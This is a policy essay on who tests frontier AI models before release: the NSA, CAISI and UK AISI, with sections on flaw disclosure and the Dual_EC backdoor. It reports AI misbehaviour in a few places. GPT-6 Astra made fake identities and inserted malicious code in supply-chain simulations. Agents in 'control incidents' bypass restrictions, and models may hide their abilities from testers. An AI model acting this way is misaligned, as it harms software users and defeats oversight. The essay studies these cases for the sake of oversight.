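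Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause stops officials from using section 3 as authority for a licence but doesn't limit what Congress could enact, so it is narrower than the prohibition DiMolfetta describes. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. It also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a company or laboratory that the government left out could not rely on the order to demand admission.

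### The halt to CAISI's public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story, which relied on unnamed sources. It identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction and called the order a win for him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The week before, OpenAI had publicly called for a stronger CAISI.

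The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies, so the instruction would have limited what the public learned but not ended the centre's access. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the story. She told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

CAISI's later publications fit the report only partly, since the centre kept publishing. It assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and later published on its successor, GLM-5.3. In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. By late 2026, NIST had also published guidance on responding to incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives its user.

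NIST's list has no reports on American models since June. That would be expected if officials had stopped such reports, but it is weak evidence because the list has few from earlier years either. Between its renaming in June 2025 and the order, CAISI published model evaluations only of DeepSeek's Chinese models. The last listed test of a model before release is a joint exercise with the British institute from before the renaming. If the instruction was real, either it exempted Chinese models or officials had relaxed it by July.

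### The unpublished framework

The deadline for the framework passed on 1 August without an announcement. Two days later, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline". The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

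On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with companies. Three sources told Axios that there was no plan to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) likewise described rules known only to a select group of companies. Allied governments and outside researchers therefore had no more access to the framework than the public did.

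AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details. The same six companies reportedly attended the 4 August meeting. xAI, which signed with CAISI in May, is on neither list, though the lists may be incomplete.

The framework applies only to closed models, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported from AFP, which cited Axios. DiMolfetta also wrote that the White House had told major developers the programme would exclude open-weight models. The June order refers to "AI models" generally, so officials must have added this limit while designing the framework. The limit explains an oddity in the guest list, since Meta and Nvidia both develop open models, which the rules would not cover.

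AFP suggested that the likely reason for the exemption was competition with China, whose developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. With the exemption, the government gave up the chance to examine open-weight models before their release. CAISI can test a model as easily as anyone else once its weights are published, but attackers get the model on the same day.

By early September the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers the lawsuit and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It presumably contains the confidentiality terms promised in the June order, including any limit on how the government may use a model.

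### Who tests now

At the end of August, the NSA's role was still partly an ambition. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said publicly that it wanted access to all models. He described many conversations with frontier companies but didn't name the companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. DiMolfetta concluded that the remarks did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully running.

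The NSA was already using a frontier model for other purposes. According to DiMolfetta, current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos. It was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Parts of the agency then lost access to Mythos 5 for a time during a dispute over export controls between Anthropic and the administration. A government body that a company has admitted can evidently lose access because of a decision made elsewhere in the same government.

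In the autumn the White House added a layer of political coordination above the testers. In late September Trump hosted AI executives and said that they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. The same month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might keep new models from the British institute. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies.

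According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, the other members include these officials:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

The group reports to Trump and to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. None of the members named in the story comes from the Commerce Department. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, wrote that Clayton and Ferguson would head the group together, while Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, described Clayton as its chair two weeks later. Gold reported that the task force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The announcement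 did not give the task force a laboratory or a right to test models, so it would have to influence admission through the agencies that its members run.

The most recent account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026), describes a much larger role for the NSA than the published rules do. VandeHei wrote that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and likened this to a secret regulatory regime. He also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration then asked the companies to pause that work, and it was unclear whether all of them did.

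Some of this is on the record. OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on 5 December about mathematical weaknesses their researchers had found in some of the encryption protecting the internet, days after the NSA published a warning and guidance on the subject. The claims about rejected models come from sources VandeHei doesn't identify. He names no model or date and doesn't explain whether "rejected" means that officials forbade a release, advised against it or declined to use the model themselves.

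If officials did block releases, they can't have done so under section 3 of the June order, because clause (c) rules that out. A company might have agreed to wait, or officials might have used other powers. The export-control dispute over Mythos 5 shows that such powers exist, and Gold's report suggests that the task force was looking for more of them in existing law. VandeHei doesn't link the rejections to any of these explanations.

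CAISI is still one of the two bodies that companies brief. It publishes guidance and assessments of Chinese models, and its agreements with five American developers give it a basis for testing their models. The number of unreleased American models it has tested since June is not public.

University researchers have no comparable place in any of these arrangements. TRAINS had only government members at its founding. Trump's list of groups for the October task force to consult includes AI companies and religious organisations but not universities. Scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories have the clearest route to access. CAISI has a research agreement with at least one outside non-profit, OpenMined, but NIST's brief notice of it doesn't mention access to a frontier model.

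## What is the case for and against intelligence agencies as testers?

Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the leading part in deciding which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. The argument for relying on an intelligence agency in this way has three premises:

1. Some dangers are impossible to judge without classified knowledge.
2. Intelligence agencies already have the cleared staff, secure buildings and hacking skill that such tests need.
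3. They have to prepare defences against these models in any case, so they should see them early.

Together, the premises make a good case for letting these agencies examine powerful models before release. The case is weaker for letting them run the whole process, including choosing the tests, setting the thresholds and deciding what happens next, because an agency can contribute secret knowledge, or learn what it has to defend against, in a test that someone else organises.

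Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued for giving spy agencies early access in May 2026, while the administration was still split over who should evaluate models. He said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA "the most capable hacking tools", according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). That sounds more like a reason to let the agency use the models than to let it test them. Himes also said the Commerce Department should have a role.

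Some evidence of the need for defence soon emerged. In June an unnamed official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours, during tests that the company ran with intelligence agencies. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, also quoted Senator Mark Warner, who had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Warner attributed the claim to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. The official cautioned that finding a flaw within hours doesn't mean exploiting it within hours. On either account, the government would want to know about such flaws before a hostile state had a similar model, and only people allowed into those systems could have run the test.

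VandeHei wrote that the NSA is the only federal agency able to red-team the top models. That is too strong, since CAISI and its British counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability in July. The NSA's staff may also be less ready than their reputation suggests. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the agency escaped the steep cuts made elsewhere but went through a politically motivated purge of its leadership in 2025. The June order contains no plan for staffing the tests.

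The NSA wants to adopt AI at least as much as it wants to check whether models are safe to release. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked for "access to all the models", which DiMolfetta pointed out could have covered everyday use as well as security testing. A presidential directive in June had told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

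### The nuclear tests of Claude

The best-documented example of classified testing for risks other than hacking comes from the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency. In April 2024 it began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether the model could help people develop nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. A pilot programme running to February 2025 extended the work to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

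After a year of testing, the two sides built a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. Anthropic describes the procedure:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish talk about building weapons from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
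3. Starting from the NNSA's examples, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts and ran them through the classifier. This spared it from showing the government its customers' conversations.
4. The NNSA checked the results against the labels it expected. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts concerned weapons, because missing 5.2% of that share gives the overall error rate of 3.8%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported a total of more than 300 prompts. If the final test used about 300, only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4% at the usual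 95% confidence level. Real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare, so at that rate false alarms would far outnumber genuine cases.

Anthropic then tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, and it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations as a group, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

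These figures measure the filter, and Anthropic's account includes none for how much dangerous nuclear knowledge the NNSA found in Claude, so an outsider can't use it to judge the model. But the account is good evidence for the premise about classified knowledge, and it shows that a secret test can lead to a fix that engineers without security clearances can build.

The NNSA's testing of Claude is weaker evidence for intelligence agencies in particular, because the NNSA isn't one. It had no obvious use for a chatbot that helps amateurs build bombs, so it had every reason to want Anthropic to fix any weakness it found. The NSA's interests are more mixed, since breaking into computers is part of its job.

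### The NSA as a user of the models it tests

Reports from 2026 suggest that the NSA was trying Mythos on American military networks, assessing its ability to find weaknesses in foreign ones, and preparing to use it in offensive operations. Curry (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that Anthropic engineers were showing NSA officials how to use the model and building custom applications with them. The Decoder wrote that Mythos could be used to break into networks in China or Iran. Curry found it unclear whether the agency was using the model in live operations.

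The NSA's experience as a user probably makes it a better tester. People who break into well-defended networks for a living know which of a model's abilities would matter to a real attacker, which benchmark questions may not capture. The problem is what happens to their findings.

A model that is good at hacking will find flaws in other people's software during testing. The agency that runs the test can either report a flaw to the software's maker so it can be fixed, or keep it secret and use it against foreign targets. A flaw the maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, and anyone else who discovers it can use it too.

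### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP ("equities" here means the agencies' competing interests). Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out the steps in the original charter of 2010:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
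2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies on the review board, among them the CIA, Homeland Security and the State Department. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their operations.
3. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If the board withholds the flaw, it reconsiders every year, or at once if it learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the same flaw.

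The U.S. government's revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosing a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. It also made the National Security Council responsible for overseeing the process.

On paper, then, the NSA isn't free to keep whatever it finds, but the public has little means of checking how this works in practice. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* records that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that the board had withheld in earlier years and then reconsidered. It doesn't give the number still withheld, and the intelligence agencies don't collect data on how many of the disclosed flaws were patched. Officials have claimed that they disclose more than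 90% of the flaws that go through the process, but outsiders can't check that without knowing the total.

The process also has gaps. It exempts flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. Michael Daniel, the former White House cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that agencies mostly ignored the process between 2010 and 2013, and that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found. Apart from the duty to report to Congress, the whole process is policy that a president can change.

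Withholding a flaw can harm everyone else. Attackers built the WannaCry ransomware using leaked Microsoft vulnerabilities that the NSA had withheld. In 2017 it crippled computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (The Washington Times, 2017). After another leak of NSA tools, Healey concluded in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the agency "almost certainly" should have told Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet about the flaws in their products.

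AI testing will put far more pressure on the process. Mozilla reportedly fixed about 270 bugs in Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview and other models (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*). Not all of those would have been usable zero-days, but they were in a single piece of software, and the board disclosed 39 flaws in a whole year. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the number of vulnerabilities AI will discover requires changes to the process. The June order created a clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, to help developers and infrastructure operators find and patch flaws. The experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises for it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

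A decent reply to the worry about hoarding is that a flaw found in pre-release testing is a poor one to save, because a few months later many people will have a model that can find it too. Secret flaws used to last longer. Those in one set that RAND studied in 2017 generally survived for seven years or more. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could reduce the supply of exploits available to governments. The case for disclosing a flaw found in pre-release testing is therefore unusually strong.

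But scarcity could also tempt an agency to use each flaw quickly, while it still has a head start. A sensible rule would be to disclose flaws found in pre-release tests by default, before the model reaches the public. The White House framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains such a rule.

An agency might also withhold weaknesses it finds in the AI model itself. If NSA testers discovered a prompt that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse, they could tell the company or keep the prompt secret in case an adversary's staff start using the same model. The 2017 charter covers vulnerabilities in "information systems and technologies", which might include such a prompt, but it predates the sale of these models.

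### The random-number standard that NIST withdrew

Critics of the NSA can cite a case in which it may have bent a technical judgement to suit its own work. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, and anyone who can predict those numbers can read the messages the keys protect. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. A NIST employee confirmed in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (Kelsey, 2014) that the NSA had supplied it.

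The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by *s* means adding it to itself *s* times. This is easy, but working backwards to find *s* is practically impossible. At each step the generator computes *s*Q and outputs most of one coordinate of the result. It also computes *s*P and uses one coordinate of that point as the next *s*.

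Now suppose that whoever chose the points first picked a private number *d* and set P = *d*Q. This person sees an output and works out the full point *s*Q, which takes about 65,000 guesses at the missing part, a trivial job for a computer. Multiplying by *d* then gives

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

which yields the next secret number, and with it everything the generator will produce from then on. To anyone who doesn't know *d*, the output looks close enough to random.

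Two outside cryptographers described the backdoor mechanism in a patent application as early as 2005, according to *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived encyclopedia entry. Public doubts about the algorithm had emerged by 2007, but NIST left it in place. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, citing memos leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had manoeuvred to become the standard's sole editor and that the algorithm contained a backdoor. NIST replied that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". About 70 government vendors were still using the algorithm that month, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). NIST withdrew it in April 2014.

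NIST then asked outside experts to review how this had happened. They included Ron Rivest of MIT, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, and the computer scientist Edward Felten of Princeton. They blamed a shortage of in-house cryptographers and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). From their individual reports, NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), drew four main recommendations:

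- Develop standards openly, document the work, and use public competitions where they suit the subject.
- Hire more technical staff, so that NIST can exercise independent judgement.
- Bring in academics and other outside experts to review particular technical topics.
- Take the NSA's advice only from "a position to assess it and reject it when warranted".

The committee also urged NIST to review its obligation to work with the NSA and to request changes to that obligation wherever it interfered with making the best standards. It didn't recommend ending the relationship. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the NSA knows a great deal about cryptography.

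In 2006 NIST, a civilian body, issued the standard and the NSA advised it. The June 2026 order on AI reverses these roles. The NSA sets the threshold and consults NIST among other bodies, but the order doesn't give NIST the power to reject the result. Outsiders spotted the problem with Dual_EC because NIST had published the algorithm, but they won't be able to inspect the AI tests, which are classified.

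The parallel is imperfect because the incentives differ. An agency that reads other people's messages gains from weak encryption, but it is less clear what the NSA would gain from a bad threshold for hacking ability. If it set the threshold too low, it would see more models early, and the burden would fall mostly on the companies. If it set the threshold too high, it would see fewer models, which Kosiba plainly doesn't want. The agency may be more tempted to slant its reports on a model afterwards, especially if it hopes to use that model.

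The NSA's conduct over encryption also counts in its favour. In December 2026 it publicly urged organisations to move to stronger encryption, and VandeHei wrote that the warning came sooner than even the AI companies had anticipated. Stronger encryption makes the NSA's own eavesdropping harder, so in this case the agency seems to have put its defensive duty first.

### Secrecy, and the limits of the NSA's expertise

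The same episode shows how hard it is to correct a secret decision. VandeHei had reported that the administration asked companies to pause their encryption research. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow that research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). A researcher who thinks such a pause was a mistake has no published reasoning to dispute, and no clear statement that the pause happened.

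Some secrecy is unavoidable. Officials reportedly feared that China might steal the companies' work, and a detailed explanation could have helped it work out what to look for. The NNSA's list of indicators suggests a compromise in which the test stays secret but yields something that people without clearances can act on. They can then repair the fault, but this won't expose an error in the test itself. Another cleared group needs access to the questions and results to find that kind of error.

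Hacking is also only one of the dangers. Uren argued that intelligence agencies should obviously take part in assessing models but shouldn't "own" the work, because no single agency has all the expertise. AI companies worry, for example, that their models could help people make biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality. If testers need classified knowledge, the right agency for each danger is the one that holds the relevant secrets, and the NNSA held the nuclear ones.

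The NSA has begun to work on loss of control, where a model acts against its operators' intentions. This is another area in which one would expect an eavesdropping agency to know little. In October 2026 its Super Intelligence Security Center joined CAISI and other agencies in publishing ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions outside the user's intent. The examples in NSA (2026) are agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data or break into systems. All three are security breaches, which the agency has decades of experience in containing. Finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities from a tester, or why it ignored an instruction, takes different skills, and the joint guidance is weak evidence that the NSA has them.

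### Surveillance and the companies' trust

The NSA intercepts foreign communications on a huge scale, and a capable model could read far more of them than its analysts can. Civil-liberties objections to this go well beyond testing, but testing is relevant to them because the agency might keep a model it received for a 30-day safety check and use it for other work. Kosiba said that people would "double-, triple-check" the agency's use of AI for compliance with the law, but that would mean the agency under suspicion supervising itself. The June order calls for rules on how the government may use the models it receives, and publishing those rules would do more to address the concern.

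Testing itself needn't involve anyone's private messages. Anthropic and the NNSA managed with artificial prompts, and the NSA could do the same.

The government's treatment of Anthropic might well make other companies hesitate to tell any part of it about a weakness in their own models. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional, as the Brennan Center recounts. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, apparently after another company had warned officials of a loophole in the models' restrictions. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all its customers, the Associated Press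 reported.

So far the reluctance has had little effect. The NSA got Mythos under an exemption despite the Pentagon dispute, and three leading companies briefed the agency on their encryption results. Himes thought the dispute had not harmed intelligence agencies in the near term but could become a "massive liability" if it continued. The programme is voluntary, so it works only while companies expect to gain by taking part.

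### Which objections depend on holding the weights

If the NSA tested every model through the company's own servers and never received a copy, the company could set limits on use, watch for breaches and cut off access. The surveillance objection would then lose much of its force, as would the fear that a safety test might turn into an offensive operation. Both are mainly objections to holding the weights on a government machine, where the developer can't see what anyone does with them. Companies' reluctance would ease too, but testing this way wouldn't protect them from a hostile decision elsewhere in the government.

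The objections based on the NSA's limited expertise outside hacking, the secrecy that prevents correction and the lesson of Dual_EC would all remain. These are objections to the NSA running the process, and they would apply even if it only wrote the benchmark and never had access to a model. They don't justify excluding its specialists from a test that another body designs and reviews.

Moving the weights or changing who is in charge wouldn't stop testers from hoarding flaws. An NSA tester with an ordinary login could still find a zero-day in a widely used program and keep it secret, and so could a tester from any other agency that hacks. Preventing this would take a disclosure rule that binds everyone who runs the tests, and someone outside the agency who can check that they follow it.

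One serious difficulty with keeping the weights away from the agency is that a test against classified networks, like the Mythos exercise, may have to run on machines the company doesn't control. The NSA has a real claim to host a model for such a test, but only for that exercise and only for as long as it takes, which is much less than hosting "all the models".

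## What is the case for and against new evaluation bodies?

Most objections to the NSA are about its running the tests, and they would be much weaker if another body ran them. The obvious candidates are CAISI and UK AISI, civilian bodies that don't break into foreign networks. Their main weakness is that neither has any power over what happens to a model after testing.

### Two bodies compared

NIST describes CAISI as the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. CAISI also tests foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks. UK AISI's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of those risks. When Britain founded it in 2023, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented the institute's research as groundwork for regulation, but Parliament still hasn't passed a law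 on frontier AI.

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a statutory basis, and companies work with both voluntarily. The British institute has far more money and staff, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article on the AI policy news site Transformer. The article puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology. UK AISI has almost six times as much. Britain's AI minister said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that it has "over a hundred" technical staff.

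| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | contact point for industry; security tests of American and foreign models | research and testing to inform governments |
| Legal basis | no statute; voluntary agreements | no statute; voluntary agreements |
| Staff | less than a third of UK AISI's | more than 100 technical experts |
| Funding | about $15 million | just under $90 million |
| Testing record | more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | 30 models, 2023–25 |

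The testing records can't show which body does more, because one model can go through several evaluations and the two bodies have done some of them together.

Computing power is harder to compare, but it isn't a major constraint for most tests. Testers who query a model on the company's servers pay only for usage. UK AISI's hardest hacking test of 2026 typically cost a few hundred dollars a run, though building it took five months of skilled work. Computing power becomes a constraint when testers have to run the model on their own machines. CAISI would then probably need help from the Energy Department, which, as Transformer notes, already has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

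### The claimed advantages

Supporters of these bodies point first to their staff. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and most of those who do have worked for a company that sells one. CAISI has hired some of them. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. Transformer reports that the centre, though small, is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington.

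New evaluation bodies also cover more kinds of danger than an intelligence agency would. In 2024 UK AISI was testing whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, manipulate people's beliefs, or act for long periods without supervision. It was also testing the models' safeguards. The NSA's benchmark, by contrast, covers only hacking.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits tests by the two bodies with "concrete security improvements" at both companies, but leaves the details to the companies' blog posts. It is still good evidence that a tester with no legal powers can get a flaw fixed, at least when the company has its own reasons to fix it.

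CAISI's share of the credit seems to have shrunk since then. Transformer looked at the testing documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. They list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The gap in funding could explain this. CAISI may also have reported flaws privately, since a company might not be free to publish what a US government tester told it.

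The remaining argument for the new bodies is that they are independent. UK AISI argued in 2024 that outside testers have no conflict of interest, even in choosing which risks to look for. The new bodies plainly have less of a conflict than a company testing its own product. They also have less of one than the NSA, since neither evaluation body would gain an operational advantage by keeping a software flaw secret.

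Their governments still have interests of their own. CAISI's instructions include defending American companies against foreign regulation, which is in tension with finding fault in those companies' models. UK AISI gets advice on its hacking tests from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Nothing suggests that UK AISI passes on flaws for spies to exploit, but a public rule against doing so would be more reassuring than describing the institute as civilian.

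### The Zero Energy tests

UK AISI's most striking recent result comes from a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for models to attack safely. An earlier range, The Last Ones, imitated a small company with weak defences, and a full attack took 32 steps. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

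The institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no weak path planted for the model to find, and its designers followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC reviewed its design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

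The institute ran three OpenAI models against the range with their cyber safeguards switched off:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved it in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved it in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

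Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence despite the small sample, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing it. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little weaker because it leaves out runs that didn't finish. The test conditions put more serious limits on what the result means for a real company. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that customers get the models with safeguards on.

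A few days of access is much more useful to a permanent body with tests ready to run than to a newcomer that would have to start from nothing. UK AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November, and could finish a 12-run test in that time only because it had spent five months preparing the range.

OpenAI launched the model in mid-November and rated its hacking ability "Critical" on the company's own scale. The institute published its agreement with the rating on 1 December, so the public learned nothing from the institute before the launch and only got confirmation afterwards. That confirmation has some value, because a company's rating of its own product is hard to trust without it. The NCSC also used the occasion to tell organisations to reassess their defences.

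UK AISI has published an unwelcome finding as well as confirming what companies had already announced. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked the software supply chain in 29.2% of a set of simulations. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects without authorisation. Earlier OpenAI models had done this less often. The bad publicity didn't end the relationship, as OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release less than two months later.

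### Access without power

Access that depends on companies' consent is still fragile, and UK AISI temporarily lost its early access to new models in the autumn of 2026. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including that no law entitles the institute to see a model and that nobody has the power to restrict or halt a release. The committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a risk. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie answers those who think UK AISI already protects the public by pointing out that it can advise a company to reduce a danger but can't compel it to.

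CAISI's experience in June 2026 suggests that a government can also ignore its own tester. CAISI's parent department, Commerce, imposed the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, and officials reportedly briefed its director, Chris Fall, on what it could do. But Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, and that CAISI's results had little influence on it. The centre had just as little influence when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it.

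UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISI, but the UK government listens to it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a transcript of a session on 30 November 2026 in which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a committee of MPs from a letter the institute had just sent him. In it, the institute warned, with a good deal of stated uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham then proposed four principles for international discussion, including checks by independent experts who might work inside the AI companies. The institute has real influence, but only for as long as the prime minister wants its advice.

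### Politics, size and staff

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he took over. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down the web page about CAISI's new agreements without explanation, and in June CAISI was reportedly ordered to stop publishing. None of this stopped the testing, but it could deter scientists who are choosing between CAISI and a better-paid job at an AI company.

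UK AISI has had an easier time politically. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, started it, and it survived the change of government in 2024. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited Sunak with it and called it "a global asset". One reason may be that Britain has few frontier developers of its own, so a harsh finding seldom embarrasses a leading British company. This explanation is speculative, and the institute could lose support if a future government decided that it was deterring investors.

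Testers hired from the companies might go easy on a former employer or a company they hope to join next, or be too hard on a rival. There is no public evidence that this has distorted a result, and the supply-chain finding did not favour OpenAI. The usual remedy is to keep people away from tests of companies they have worked for. A body as small as CAISI can't do that often, because it may have only one or two people who understand a given method. A background at one company can also make a tester unacceptable to officials who are feuding with it, as the Burns affair shows.

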